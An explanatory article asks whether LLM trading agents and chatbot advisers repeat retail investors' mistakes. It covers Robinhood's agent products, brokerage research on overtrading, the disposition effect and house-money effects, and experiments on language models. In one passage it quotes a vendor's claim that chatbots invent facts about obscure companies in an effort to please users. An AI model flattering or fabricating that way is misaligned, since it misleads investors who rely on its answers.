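# Do LLM trading agents and financial advisers repeat retail investors' mistakes?

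## What are LLM trading agents and advisers, and what would count as repeating a human mistake?

Large language models (LLMs) are programs trained on very large collections of human writing to continue a text. Their makers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. Retail investors, people who invest their own money, have been asking these models about shares for several years. In 2026 several brokers began letting the models place trades. An *LLM agent* is a language model that can use tools, such as a brokerage account, to take repeated steps without a person choosing each one.

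Decades of research has found that many human investors lose money through recurring mistakes: they trade too often, sell shares that have risen while keeping those that have fallen, and change how much risk they take after a gain or a loss. Whether LLMs do the same depends partly on how they behave and partly on what counts as the same mistake.

### What customers can use

On 27 May, in the first of two steps, Robinhood, an American broker with roughly 29 million customers, opened its platform to agents that customers bring from elsewhere (Robinhood, 2026). This suited people who already knew how to run an agent. The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that links AI agents to outside apps and services. At launch they could trade only shares, but the comparison site Finder reports that options and crypto have since been added.

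Robinhood's next product, Robinhood Agents, removed that hurdle. Announced on 29 September (Robinhood, 2026), the agents run inside the company's ordinary app. A customer names the agent, funds an account for it, picks a model and types instructions in plain English. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, described a demonstration that offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The instructions ranged from "Buy $200 of Ford stock" to standing orders that Robinhood calls Loops. A Loop might check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions hold, or look for opportunities overnight.

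Roberts wrote that all 29 million customers would have access that week. Robinhood, however, described the agents as coming soon to eligible US customers, and Loops as coming soon too. A month later, on the company's earnings call of 27 October, chief executive Vlad Tenev said that customers could now trade through an agent in the app, but that the feature was still at an early stage, according to the Chinese transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

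A Robinhood trading agent can access only the money in its own separate account. Customers can cap how much it trades at a time, and they can disconnect an outside agent with a tap. A built-in agent needs the customer's approval for each trade unless the customer turns approvals off. The customer bears the loss from a bad trade even when approvals are off, according to PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026).

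By late September, Robinhood said, more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts, and agents were using "Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day". Both figures have circulated widely, but Roberts changed the meaning of the second by describing agents as "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. In MCP, a tool is a function that the agent can call, and most calls need not be trades, since looking up a price or checking the cash balance is also a call. Thirty million calls a day across 150,000 accounts is an average of about 200 per account, including accounts whose owners have lost interest. That average would be extraordinary for trades but is unremarkable for software calls. Robinhood gave no count of trades alongside the figure, so it can't be used to judge whether the agents trade too much.

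The sums at stake are still small. Tenev said customers held more than $250 million in agentic accounts, according to 金融界. That averages about $1,700 across 150,000 accounts, though the average is rough because the account count is a month older than the dollar figure and some accounts may be empty.

Other firms offer the connector without the built-in agent. The crypto exchange Coinbase has let customers' agents trade for them since June, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Lets User Connects AI Agents to Trading Accounts* (2026), and Roberts lists eToro and Public as doing the same. The German broker Scalable Capital has opened its platform to the major AI assistants, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). Charles Schwab has been slower, with a pilot that lets traders connect a single AI model but bars it from moving client funds, according to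 EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026).

### Agents, chatbots and robo-advisers

Agents that trade and chatbots that advise are different products, so evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other. In *Types of AI Agents*, FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, distinguishes "trade execution agents", which analyse markets, generate strategies and carry out transactions, from "conversational agents", which use natural language to understand what a user wants and respond. A chatbot's user still has to read the answer, believe it and place the order. The user can make a mistake at any of these steps, but can also avoid a bad trade by ignoring the suggestion.

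Chatbots probably reach far more investors than trading agents do. *Personal finance and AI*, by Katanich, cites an eToro survey of 11,000 retail investors in 13 countries, in which nearly one in five used AI tools to make or adjust portfolio decisions. The survey did not establish which tools they used. OpenAI told Katanich that ChatGPT is trained to offer information on financial decisions and leave definitive advice to licensed professionals.

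In practice, the same agent can both advise and trade. A Robinhood customer can discuss a share with an agent, hear a case for buying it, and then have the agent buy it. Robinhood maintains that hosting such an agent does not amount to giving advice.

Robo-advisers predate LLM advisers, and the classic kind contains no language model. The customer answers a questionnaire about age, goals and risk tolerance, a formula assigns a mix of funds, and the software restores that mix when price changes shift it. Programmers wrote the rules, and the same inputs produce the same trades. Any bias comes from those rules, so an auditor can trace it to a line of code, which isn't possible with a language model. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, or change its answer when the customer rewords the question.

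### One cycle of a trading agent

Suppose a customer puts $1,500 into an agent's account and asks it to review five stocks each morning. At the set time, the *harness* starts the review. The harness is the software around the model: its prompts, the data it is shown, the user's settings and the connection that sends orders to the broker. The harness assembles a text containing the customer's instructions, current holdings and cash, recent prices and perhaps some news.

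The model continues this text, usually with some reasoning followed by a request or a decision. If it requests the latest price of a share, for example, the harness fetches the price, adds it to the text and runs the model again. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an agent on Robinhood's connector can retrieve the portfolio's value, the buying power and other account information. The model may make several requests before it outputs a decision, and on many mornings the sensible decision is not to trade.

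If the model decides to trade, it writes an order in a fixed format that gives the share, whether to buy or sell, how many, and the kind of price. The order is only text until the harness passes it to the broker. FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood*, the documentation for one harness, describes a default configuration in which a live run does everything except send the orders. In other set-ups, the order waits for the customer's approval or goes straight through. The broker then fills it, possibly at a slightly different price from the one the model used. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* explains that every order appears in an activity record.

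The harness then adds the record to the model's context, the text it works from on its next run. A language model keeps no memory of its trades between runs, so it can take into account that it bought a share at $40 only if the harness includes that fact, or something from which the model can work it out, in the text. A person who bought at $40 cannot easily forget it. An agent's designer can choose whether to include the purchase price, the running profit or loss and the history of past decisions, and how many times a day the model decides whether to trade.

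### Behaviour, cause and loss

A claim that an agent repeats a human mistake might be about its behaviour, the cause of that behaviour, or the money lost, and one of these claims can be true when another is false.

Behaviour is the easiest to measure, since researchers can apply to an agent's trades the statistics they developed for people. Take the *disposition effect*, the tendency to sell holdings that have risen since purchase more readily than holdings that have fallen. The usual measure compares two proportions on the days when an investor sells something:

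- PGR, the proportion of gains realised, is the number of winning positions sold divided by all the winning positions that the investor could have sold.
- PLR, the proportion of losses realised, is the same fraction for losing positions.

An agent can show a disposition effect, measured as a proportion of gains realized (PGR) above the proportion of losses realized (PLR), just by following its customer's instructions. For example, a customer puts $500 in each of two funds, A and B, and tells the agent to keep them at equal value. Fund A rises to $600 and fund B falls to $450, so the account is worth $1,050 and the target for each fund is $525. The agent sells $75 of A and buys $75 of B. Because it has sold from its one winner and not from its one loser, its PGR is 1 and its PLR is 0, which is the largest disposition effect possible on this measure.

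The purchase prices did not affect that trade. If the customer had instead paid $700 for A and $400 for B, with market values still at $600 and $450, A would be a losing position and B a winning one. The rule would still sell $75 of A, but the PGR would be 0 and the PLR 1. An investor reluctant to sell at a loss would have hesitated to sell A in this second case, whereas the rebalancing agent makes the same trade in both. A researcher who saw only the first account would have wrongly diagnosed a bias.

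When Robinhood launched its connector, the uses it suggested included rebalancing a portfolio and running a "mean reversion" strategy, which buys shares that have fallen unusually far and sells them when they return to their average. Unless the customer adds a stop-loss order, this strategy keeps any shares that don't recover, so its trades would be very hard to tell from those of an ordinary investor who clings to losers. A customer convinced that fallen shares always bounce back can also write that belief into the instructions, and an agent that follows them perfectly will then repeat the customer's mistake rather than make its own.

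Establishing a cause therefore takes an experiment. As with funds A and B, the experiment would change only what the customer paid, keep the market prices, news and instructions fixed, and test whether the agent's decision changes. If it does, the purchase price is driving the sale, as it does in people who show the effect. Whether "the same cause" should require more than this is debatable. One common account of the human habit is that people feel pride in closing a winner and regret at admitting a loser, and a model might respond to the purchase price without anything resembling either feeling. For the customer, knowing that the purchase price drives the sale is probably enough, because it already suggests a remedy, which is to stop showing the model that price.

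The loss is measured against a baseline, usually *buy-and-hold*, which means buying a fixed portfolio once and keeping it. An agent can trade like a biased person and still come out ahead if the shares it sold happen to fall afterwards, so a good result does not show that its decisions were unbiased. Katanich reports on a 38-stock fund that the comparison site Finder set up in 2023, with ChatGPT designing it and managing almost all of it. After two and a half years the fund was up nearly 55 per cent, more than 18 percentage points ahead of the average of the UK's ten most popular funds. That result comes from one portfolio over one period, and it is very little evidence about whether ChatGPT sells winners too early.

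An agent can also lose money in ways that no retail investor would. Robinhood's disclosures warn that agents can misinterpret instructions or act on outdated information. Agents can also add charges. Most of the extra data services that Robinhood sells for its agents cost about $10 a month after a free trial. On a $1,700 account, one such subscription takes about 7 per cent of the balance in a year, whether or not the agent trades, and any fee for the model is extra.

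### Why expect the habits to carry over, and why not?

LLMs might pick up human investing habits because they learn from what people write. People who write about investing constantly mention locking in profits, waiting to get back to even, and buying a share because it has "done well". A model that learns to continue such passages may plausibly learn the habits along with the phrasing, and it doesn't need feelings to do so. Training on human approval could add to the problem if people prefer answers that agree with them. Gaby Diamant, whose company BridgeWise sells a rival kind of AI research, told Katanich that a chatbot asked about an obscure company will invent things because it tries to please. That mechanism is plausible, though Diamant has a commercial reason to say so.

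On the other hand, much of what drives the human errors seems to be missing in a model. It has no savings at risk, no family to answer to after a loss and presumably no pride, and it does not get bored in a quiet market. Its training text also includes finance textbooks and research papers that identify and measure these errors, along with advice on avoiding them, which it can usually repeat when asked. An agent can also apply a written rule more consistently over time than most people do.

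Neither argument settles much on its own. The absence of emotion rules out only the causes that require it, and a model can pick up a habit from text without emotion. Knowing the textbook also offers limited protection, since many people can define the disposition effect and still hold on to their losing investments. The training text contains both the habit and the warning against it, and which of them shapes a decision may depend on what the harness shows the model. A question phrased like an exam problem invites the textbook answer, but the model may not apply that answer when it is given a table of holdings with percentage gains and losses and told to maximise returns.

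If that is right, models should look more rational in questionnaires than when running an account, and the two kinds of test should not be pooled. The age of the tests is another complication, because most published ones used models older than the GPT-6 and Opus 4.8 versions available to Robinhood's customers. A newer model's training text may well include the papers that reported its predecessors' biases.

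## Which mistakes do retail investors make, and what do they cost?

Most of what economists know about retail investors' mistakes comes from brokerage records, which show what people did with their own money and at what price. The harm from frequent trading and the preference for selling winners are both well documented. How people react to earlier gains and losses is much less clear, and good experiments have found opposite effects.

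### Trading too often

*Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) studied 66,465 households that held shares through a large American discount broker between January 1991 and December 1996. A discount broker carries out orders cheaply and leaves the choice of shares to the customer. The median household held $16,210 of shares in two or three companies. The average household replaced more than 75 per cent of its shares in a year, though the median household replaced about 30 per cent.

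Barber and Odean sorted the households into five equal groups by *turnover*, the value of the shares traded as a percentage of the portfolio, and compared the groups' average monthly returns before and after trading costs.

| Group | Monthly turnover | Monthly return before costs | Monthly return after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active fifth | 0.19% | 1.483% | 1.470% |
| Second | 1.24% | 1.472% | 1.411% |
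| Third | 2.89% | 1.489% | 1.361% |
| Fourth | 5.98% | 1.511% | 1.267% |
| Most active fifth | 21.49% | 1.548% | 1.009% |

The groups earned nearly the same returns before costs, but after costs, returns fell with every step up in turnover. The least active group earned 18.5 per cent a year and the most active 11.4 per cent, while the US market returned 17.9 per cent.

In the 1990s, buying a share and later selling it cost the average customer about 3 per cent in commission, excluding trades under $1,000. The bid-ask spread, the gap between the price at which an investor can buy a share and the lower price at which they can sell it, cost another 1 per cent.

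Comparing households with the market can be unfair to those that prefer small or risky companies, so Barber and Odean also compared each household's return with what it would have earned by keeping the portfolio it held at the start of the year. On this measure, the average household lost about 2 per cent a year by trading, and the most active fifth lost about 7 per cent. Accounts in that fifth started with an average of $21,560, so they lost roughly $1,500 a year. About five-sixths of the loss came from trading costs and the rest from poor choices.

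Results varied widely around these averages. After costs, 43 per cent of households beat the market, and a quarter beat it by more than half a percentage point a month. Some may have been skilled, but many must have been lucky, since they each held shares in only two or three companies.

How much of this applies in 2026 is debatable, because Robinhood and many of its rivals charge no commission on US shares, and spreads on large companies have narrowed. If the most active households had paid only the 1 per cent spread, trading would have cost them about 2.6 per cent a year instead of 6.5 per cent. Commission-free trades do less harm, but investors also lose one of their few reasons to hesitate before trading.

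The American data come from one broker and don't identify who was on the other side of the trades. *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) covers both sides because it uses the complete trading history of every investor in Taiwan. Individuals as a group lost 3.8 percentage points a year, and their losses equalled 2.2 per cent of Taiwan's gross domestic product. Institutions gained 1.5 percentage points a year, and foreign institutions took half of those profits, according to UC Davis' *Individuals Lose Playing the Market*.

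Apart from fees and taxes, virtually all of individual investors' trading losses in Taiwan came from aggressive orders, which investors price to trade at once instead of waiting for someone to accept their offer. They lost this money to whoever took the other side of the trade.

*Do Individual Day Traders Make Money?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2004), by the same team, reports that more than eight in ten of Taiwan's day traders, who buy and sell a share within the day, lost money in a typical six-month period. The heaviest day traders made profits before trading costs, but not enough to cover them. A small group with good past results kept earning enough to cover their costs. High turnover is therefore a mistake, called *overtrading*, only when the trades earn less than they cost, which is the case for most people.

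Barber and Odean attributed frequent trading to overconfidence, and tested this by comparing the returns of active and inactive investors. A rational investor trades only when the expected gain at least covers the cost. If everyone did that, active traders would earn more than inactive ones before costs and about the same after. Investors who overrate their own information also make trades whose gains don't cover the costs, so they should earn less than inactive investors after costs. The households that traded most did earn less after costs, as the overconfidence explanation predicts.

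Investors may also become more overconfident with experience, if they credit themselves for lucky gains. In Odean and Barber's article *Overconfident*, the shares that investors bought did worse over the following year than the shares they sold, by an average of more than two per cent. These investors overestimated how much they knew and, before trading costs, would on average have done better making the opposite trade.

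Overconfidence is not the only possible explanation, because attention also affects what investors buy. An investor choosing a share to buy has thousands of options and will mostly consider those that have been in the news or whose prices have moved sharply. When selling, they usually choose from a handful of holdings. In *The Behavior of Individual Investors*, a review of the field, Barber and Odean (2011) concluded that limited attention and past returns heavily influence what people buy. *Extrapolation*, the belief that recent price changes will continue, would also lead people to buy shares that have recently risen.

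Other people trade because they enjoy it, and for them part of the loss is the price of a hobby, although $1,500 a year is a lot to pay on a $21,560 account. All three motives produce high turnover and low returns after costs, so comparing groups by turnover isn't enough to tell them apart. In *Rationalizing Trading Frequency and Returns*, Bonaparte and Cooper (2010) tried to reproduce the American figures with formal models. Neither rational investors facing trading costs nor several versions of overconfident investors fitted the data, so why people trade often remains much less certain than what it costs them.

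### Selling winners and keeping losers

Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman named the disposition effect in 1985. *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?* (Odean, 1998) later introduced the comparison of PGR with PLR, using 10,000 accounts at an American discount broker from 1987 to 1993. Gains and losses are "realised" on positions an investor sold and "paper" on positions the investor kept. PGR is realised gains / (realised gains + paper gains), and PLR is the same fraction for losses.

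Suppose an investor has 12 realised gains and 60 paper gains, totalled over the days on which they sold. Their proportion of gains realised (PGR) is 12/72, or 0.167. If they also have 6 realised losses and 70 paper losses over those days, their proportion of losses realised (PLR) is 6/76, or 0.079. The investor was about twice as likely to sell any given winner as any given loser.

The proportion of gains realized (PGR) and the proportion of losses realized (PLR) account for how many winners and losers an investor holds. This matters in a rising market, when most holdings are winners and even an investor with no preference would sell more winners than losers. For example, someone who owns 90 winners and 10 losers and sells a tenth of each sells nine winners and one loser, but the PGR and PLR are both 0.1.

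The method also needs a rule for holdings priced close to what the investor paid. *Does social media information affect individual investor disposition effect?* (2026) applies Odean's method to users of the Chinese investing network Xueqiu. It counts a holding as a paper loss only if the investor paid more than the day's highest price.

PGR depends on how many stocks an account holds, which is a problem for small accounts. An investor who sells one winner has a PGR of 0.5 that day if she held two winners, but 0.05 if she held twenty. Comparing the PGR of an agent with five stocks to that of a household with thirty would therefore be meaningless. The gap between PGR and PLR within one account is a safer measure, though it also grows as the number of holdings shrinks.

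Odean found that, over the whole year, the proportion of gains realised (PGR) was 0.148 and the proportion of losses realised (PLR) was 0.098, so these investors were about 50 per cent more likely to sell a given winner than a given loser. In December they were more likely to sell a given loser, because selling losers cut their tax bills.

Rebalancing and the higher cost of trading low-priced shares can be good reasons to sell winners rather than losers, but neither explained the investors' preference for selling winners. Rebalancing produced a false disposition effect in the example of funds A and B. Someone who is rebalancing normally sells only part of a winning position, so Odean repeated the count with only the sales of complete positions, and the preference remained.

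Over the following year, the winning stocks that investors sold beat the market by about 2.4 percentage points, while the losing stocks they kept lagged it by about 1.0 point. An investor who had sold the loser and kept the winner would have earned about 3.4 points more over that year, before tax.

Tax adds to the cost of selling winners and keeping losers. Suppose an investor needs $5,000 and owns two holdings worth $5,000 each, one with a $1,000 gain and the other with a $1,000 loss. At a 15 per cent tax rate, the investor owes $150 after selling the winner. Selling the loser incurs no tax, and the investor can set the $1,000 loss against gains elsewhere, which saves $150. Part of that $300 difference is timing, since the tax on the winner falls due whenever the investor sells it, but postponing a tax bill for ten years is in effect an interest-free loan. In a tax-sheltered retirement account,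 these tax effects don't arise, and selling winners costs only whatever they would have gone on to earn.

Investors in Finland and China show the same habit. Grinblatt and Keloharju (2001), in *What Makes Investors Trade?*, followed the Finnish stock market day by day for two years and found investors reluctant to realise losses, even though some also sold losers for tax reasons. *Corporate transparency and the disposition effect* (2026) describes a study of 30,512 Chinese brokerage accounts in which the effect was weaker among more sophisticated investors. It also cites three recent studies that link a stronger disposition effect with larger losses. That link is a correlation, and it may arise because inexperienced investors both hold on to losers and choose worse shares.

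The usual explanation is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979. They argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as the price they paid, instead of by their total wealth. In one of their experiments, which Financial Advisor magazine reprints, one group received an imaginary $1,000 and chose between gaining another $500 for certain and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. Another group received an imaginary $2,000 and chose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both groups were therefore choosing between a certain $1,500 and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Yet 84 per cent of the first group took the certain gain, while 69 per cent of the second group chose the gamble over the certain loss.

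On this view, each extra dollar of gain on a share brings less pleasure than the one before, and each extra dollar of loss brings less pain. The pleasure of a gain can be roughly represented by the square root of its size in dollars. If an investor paid $40 for a share that now trades at $50 and is equally likely to finish at $40 or $60, selling gives a certain $10 gain, worth √10, or 3.16. Keeping the share gives an even chance of a $20 gain or no gain, worth half of √20, or 2.24, so the investor sells.

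Now suppose the share has fallen to $30 and is equally likely to finish at $20 or $40. Selling brings a certain pain of 3.16, while keeping it brings an expected pain of 2.24, so the investor keeps it. Prospect theory also holds that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, but this does not change either choice here because it multiplies both pains by the same factor.

In formal models, however, prospect theory doesn't always produce a disposition effect. Barberis and Xiong (2009), as summarised in *Closing a mental account* (Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber, 2020), found that it does so more reliably if people feel gains and losses when they sell rather than while the price moves. This fits the explanation that investors sell winners to feel pride and hold losers to avoid regret.

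If people enjoyed closing at a profit, we would expect sales to jump as soon as a share rises above its purchase price. *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize their Losses?* (Ben-David and Hirshleifer, 2011) found little evidence of such a jump. Instead, it found a V-shaped pattern: the chance of selling rose with the size of the gain and, for shares the investor had not held long, also with the size of the loss. A big price move in either direction may lead people to change their minds about a share. The disposition effect can still exist, because the chance of selling can rise faster with gains than with losses, but the finding weakens the case that pleasure causes it.

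A simpler possibility is that investors expect prices to reverse, with winners falling back and losers recovering. In Odean's data, this belief was wrong on average over the following year, but investors could still have acted on it. An experiment by Weber and Camerer (1998) is evidence against this belief being the full explanation. According to Merkle and colleagues, the disposition effect shrank significantly when the experimenters automatically sold every share at the end of each period. Participants who expected their losers to rebound could have bought them back, but many evidently did not want to own those shares once they had been sold for them.

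Kaustia wrote in *Prospect Theory and the Disposition Effect* (2010) that studies had convincingly shown that investors are reluctant to realise losses, but that the cause was unclear. This still seems right.

### Taking more or less risk after a gain or a loss

The *house-money effect* is a greater willingness to take risks after a win, named after gamblers who treat their winnings as the casino's money. In experiments for *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990), Thaler and Johnson offered people who had just won or lost $30 an even chance of winning or losing $9. Most of those who had won accepted, while 60 per cent of those who had lost refused. *Risk aversion, gambling with the house's money, and playing long shots* (2009), a trading blog's summary of the paper, puts the share of winners who accepted at 77 per cent, but Thaler's own later account puts it at 70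 per cent.

A calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a dollar lost hurts twice as much as a dollar gained pleases. The $9 bet is then worth half of 9 minus half of 18, or −4.5, so a sensible person with those feelings refuses it. In the model that Merkle and colleagues use, losses that only reduce earlier winnings hurt no more than a missed gain. For someone $30 ahead, the same bet is worth half of 9 minus half of 9, or zero, so they no longer have a reason to refuse it. The extra pain returns once a possible loss exceeds the winnings, so the model also predicts that people will avoid betting more than they have won.

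About 70 per cent of the people who were behind took a bet when it offered a chance to get back to zero. Thaler and Johnson called this the *break-even effect*, and used it to explain why racegoers who are losing bet on long shots late in the day. Someone who is $30 down could recover the loss with a $30 bet on an even-money favourite, but may prefer a $2 bet at 15 to 1, which could also recover it and risks only another $2. The investor's equivalent might be a cheap option that pays out only after a large price move.

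Professionals make such mistakes too. In *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?*, Coval and Shumway (2005) studied traders who dealt for their own account at the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange. Traders who had lost money in the morning regularly took above-average risk in the afternoon. Trying to recover their losses cost them money directly, because they bought at higher prices and sold at lower prices than those of shortly before.

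Experienced poker players also played less cautiously after losing a big pot, as Smith and colleagues found in *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses* (2009). Racetrack bettors instead became more careful after losing and took more risk after winning, mostly with the money they had won, according to *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* (Suhonen and Saastamoinen, 2018). The bettors still liked to finish even, but did not necessarily choose riskier bets to do so.

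In *The Realization Effect*, Imas (2016) suggested that such findings might be reconciled by whether the person regards the loss as final. As *Clean Slate* describes the design, participants made four investment decisions in a row. After the third, some of those who had lost money handed over their losses in cash, while others who had lost the same amount were only told their balance. Those who had paid took less risk in the fourth round, and those whose losses were still on paper took more. On this reading, the Chicago traders' morning losses would count as paper losses if traders close their mental accounts only at the end of the day, although many of those losses were already final in accounting terms.

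Later tests have not fully supported this distinction. Merkle and colleagues repeated Imas's experiment with 203 people, who could stake up to €2 on each throw of a die. One number out of six paid seven times the stake, and the rest paid nothing. People with paper losses bet 16 cents more than people who had settled their losses, compared with 38 cents more in the original. The 16-cent difference was not statistically significant. After gains, the difference was 22 cents and significant. Players with paper gains almost never staked more than they had won, as the house-money account predicts.

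Merkle and colleagues then tested bets with an even chance of winning, and bets with a likely small win and an unlikely large loss. In both cases, people no longer chased their losses, and it made no significant difference whether the earlier result was on paper or settled. Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, also found little difference between paper and settled results when the gambles carried a small chance of a large loss. In that experiment, people took more risk after gains and less after losses.

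Loss-chasing may thus depend on having access to a bet with a small chance of a large gain, like a lottery ticket. If so, a customer trading far out-of-the-money options is more likely to chase losses than one holding a broad index fund. The house-money effect is strongest in questionnaires and weakest in field experiments, so studies that use imaginary winnings may overstate it.

Meyer and Pagel, in *Fully Closed*, studied real investments in mutual funds that shut down and returned the money, which forced investors to realize a gain or a loss. Investors put more of the money back into the market after a gain than after a loss. The forced sales are useful evidence because people who choose to sell may already have decided to take less risk.

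*Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2025) uses brokerage records and experiments to compare what people planned with what they later did. People planned to keep taking risks after gains and stop after losses, but in practice they took gains early and chased their losses. More of them were willing to take the risk at all if they could commit to their plan in advance.

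That comparison avoids a problem with the other studies. Nobody can say how much risk an investor should take after losing $500, because it depends on the investor's wealth, other plans and view of the market. But an investor who planned to sell at a 10 per cent loss and is still holding at a 30 per cent loss has either learned something new or broken the plan, and a researcher can check whether there was any news.

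An investor may both cut gains early and gamble with house money, by selling a winner quickly and then making a larger bet with the proceeds. But the two ideas can also lead to conflicting predictions about what someone will do with a paper gain, and researchers have not settled when each applies. These studies also give no annual cost for reacting to past results to compare with the 7 per cent that the most active American households lost by trading.

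### What to look for in an agent's trading log

The human evidence therefore gives a firmer standard for some tests of agents than for others. An agent that loses its returns to frequent trading is doing what the active households did, and one with a PGR well above its PLR resembles Odean's investors, at least in behaviour. But the Chicago traders bet more after a loss while the racetrack bettors bet less, so calling an agent's response to losses "human-like" is not very informative unless the test specifies whether the loss was still on paper and what kinds of bet were on offer.

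All the measures below require a log that includes the agent's orders, what it held on days when it could have sold, and what it paid. Ideally, the log also includes the exit it planned when it bought. Turnover is the simplest to compute, and US regulators also use it when they suspect a broker of trading a customer's account excessively.

| Mistake | Measure | What the log must contain | Pattern that would suggest the mistake |
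|---|---|---|---|
| Overtrading | Annual turnover, and the return after costs minus the return on the portfolio held at the start of the year (Barber and Odean) | Starting holdings, every trade with its price and fees, and later market prices | High turnover and a return below that of the untouched portfolio |
| Disposition effect | PGR minus PLR on days with a sale, counted again using only sales of complete positions (Odean) | Purchase prices, all holdings on each selling day, and that day's high and low prices | A positive gap that remains in the second count |
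| House-money effect | Change in the size and volatility of new positions after gains, with paper and realised gains kept apart (Merkle and colleagues) | Account value before each decision, and the size and volatility of each new position | More risk after gains, with possible losses kept within the winnings |
| Break-even effect | The same change after losses, the share of bets that could restore the starting balance, and actual exits compared with planned ones (Thaler and Johnson; Heimer and colleagues) | The items above, the possible payoff of each bet, and the exit planned at purchase | More risk or longer odds after losses, or losing positions kept past the planned exit |

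## Do language models sell winners and hold losers?

Published experiments disagree about whether language models show a disposition effect. In a simulated auction, agents sold slightly more often when they had a gain. In a test that forced models to buy or sell, they sold most of the time when they had a gain and bought when they had a loss. Other researchers asked models portfolio questions and reported almost no effect. All these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and no published study appears to report the proportion of gains realized (PGR) and the proportion of losses realized (PLR) for agents trading real accounts.

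*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), one of the early tests, asked models whether they would rather sell an asset that had risen or one that had fallen. Later tests were more complex, giving models portfolios to manage or markets to trade in, and sometimes assigning them personalities.

### An auction with a known value

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) built markets in which every trader was a language model. They used fourteen models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Some markets had 20 agents using the same model, and others had 24 agents split evenly between two models.

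Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares. After three practice rounds, the agents traded for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent read the recent prices and its own recent trades, wrote its plans, forecast the price and submitted orders. The software set the price at which the most shares would trade. Agents could not borrow money or sell shares they did not own.

A share in this market is worth 14 in every round, and the experimenters told the agents this in the prompt. Each round, a share pays 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, so it earns 0.7 on average. Cash earns 5 per cent a round, so 14 units of cash also earn 0.7. After the last round, the experimenters buy back every share for 14.

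For each agent in each round, Ouyang and Sui recorded whether it ordered more sales than purchases, and whether the latest price was above its average purchase price. They treated the four starting shares as bought at 14, and sales did not change the average. An agent that started by buying two more shares at 17 would have an average of (4 × 14 + 2 × 17) / 6, or 15.

The table shows how much a gain raised the probability that an agent was a net seller.

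| What the regression holds constant | Without the agent's forecasts | With the agent's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between agents | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| Differences between agents, rounds and runs of the market | 0.039 | 0.033 |

A coefficient of 0.039 means that an agent with a gain was 3.9 percentage points more likely to be a net seller. All four coefficients are statistically significant, though the 0.016 coefficient is only barely so. Ouyang and Sui concluded that the purchase price influences an agent's trades independently of the agent's own price expectations.

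The 0.050 happens to equal the gap between PGR and PLR in Odean's brokerage accounts, but the two numbers measure different things. Odean counted completed sales by people who could choose among several holdings. Ouyang and Sui counted orders, whether or not they were filled, in a market with only one stock. An agent that bought more after the price fell would also raise their coefficient, even if it never sold a winner early.

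### A gain or an overpriced share?

The main weakness of the auction result is that the assumed purchase price, 14, is also the share's true value. An agent that has never bought a share has no purchase price to be attached to, because it received its four shares free. When the market price rises to 16, Ouyang and Sui record a gain, but the agent should sell anyway because the share is overpriced. The 16 units of cash would earn 0.80 a round, whereas the share pays 0.70 on average and the experimenters will eventually buy it for 14.

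A sensible trader could therefore appear to have a strong disposition effect. Suppose an agent always sells above 14 and buys below 14, regardless of what it paid for its shares. As long as its average purchase price stays at 14, its coefficient would be close to 1. The measured coefficients are far smaller. If one agent in 25 followed this rule, and a gain made no difference to the others, the pooled coefficient would be about 0.04.

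Purchases at prices other than 14, the share's value, help to separate a gain from overpricing. An agent that paid an average of 15 has no gain when the price is 15, although the share is overpriced. But none of the four regressions controls for mispricing, because none includes the gap between the market price and 14. Controlling for round and run doesn't solve this, because the two controls enter separately. They remove what is typical of round ten across all runs and what is typical of one run across all its rounds, but the price in round ten of a particular run can still be far above 14.

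Controlling for forecasts answers part of the objection. If an agent sells at 17 because it expects the price to fall, its forecast should reflect that. The coefficients shrink when the forecasts are included, which implies that agents with gains tended to be less optimistic about the price. The coefficient falls by about two-thirds in the simpler regression but by only about 15 per cent in the fuller one.

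However, controlling for an agent's forecast of the market price does not control for its judgement about value. An agent might expect the price to stay at 17 for the next ten rounds and still have good reason to sell, since 17 units of cash earn 0.85 a round and the share pays only 0.70. The control does not capture this reason because the forecast shows no fall. The longest forecast was for ten rounds ahead, so forecasts made in the early rounds did not reach the final buyout at 14.

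A model's stated beliefs may also be a poor guide to its choices. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed models images unrelated to an investment's payoff and asked them to choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Pleasant images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but barely changed the models' estimates of the odds. This is probably less of a problem in the auction, where the agents' orders followed their forecasts closely.

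Controlling for forecasts can also hide a real bias. *Irrational beliefs may drive the disposition effect* describes an experiment in which 34 per cent of 237 finance professionals showed the effect, apparently because they changed their beliefs too little after news about an asset. If an agent sells a winner because it wrongly forecasts that the price will fall back, a regression that holds the forecast constant does not count that mistake as bias. The 0.033 could therefore be too high because it includes sensible selling, or too low because it leaves out sales caused by mistaken beliefs.

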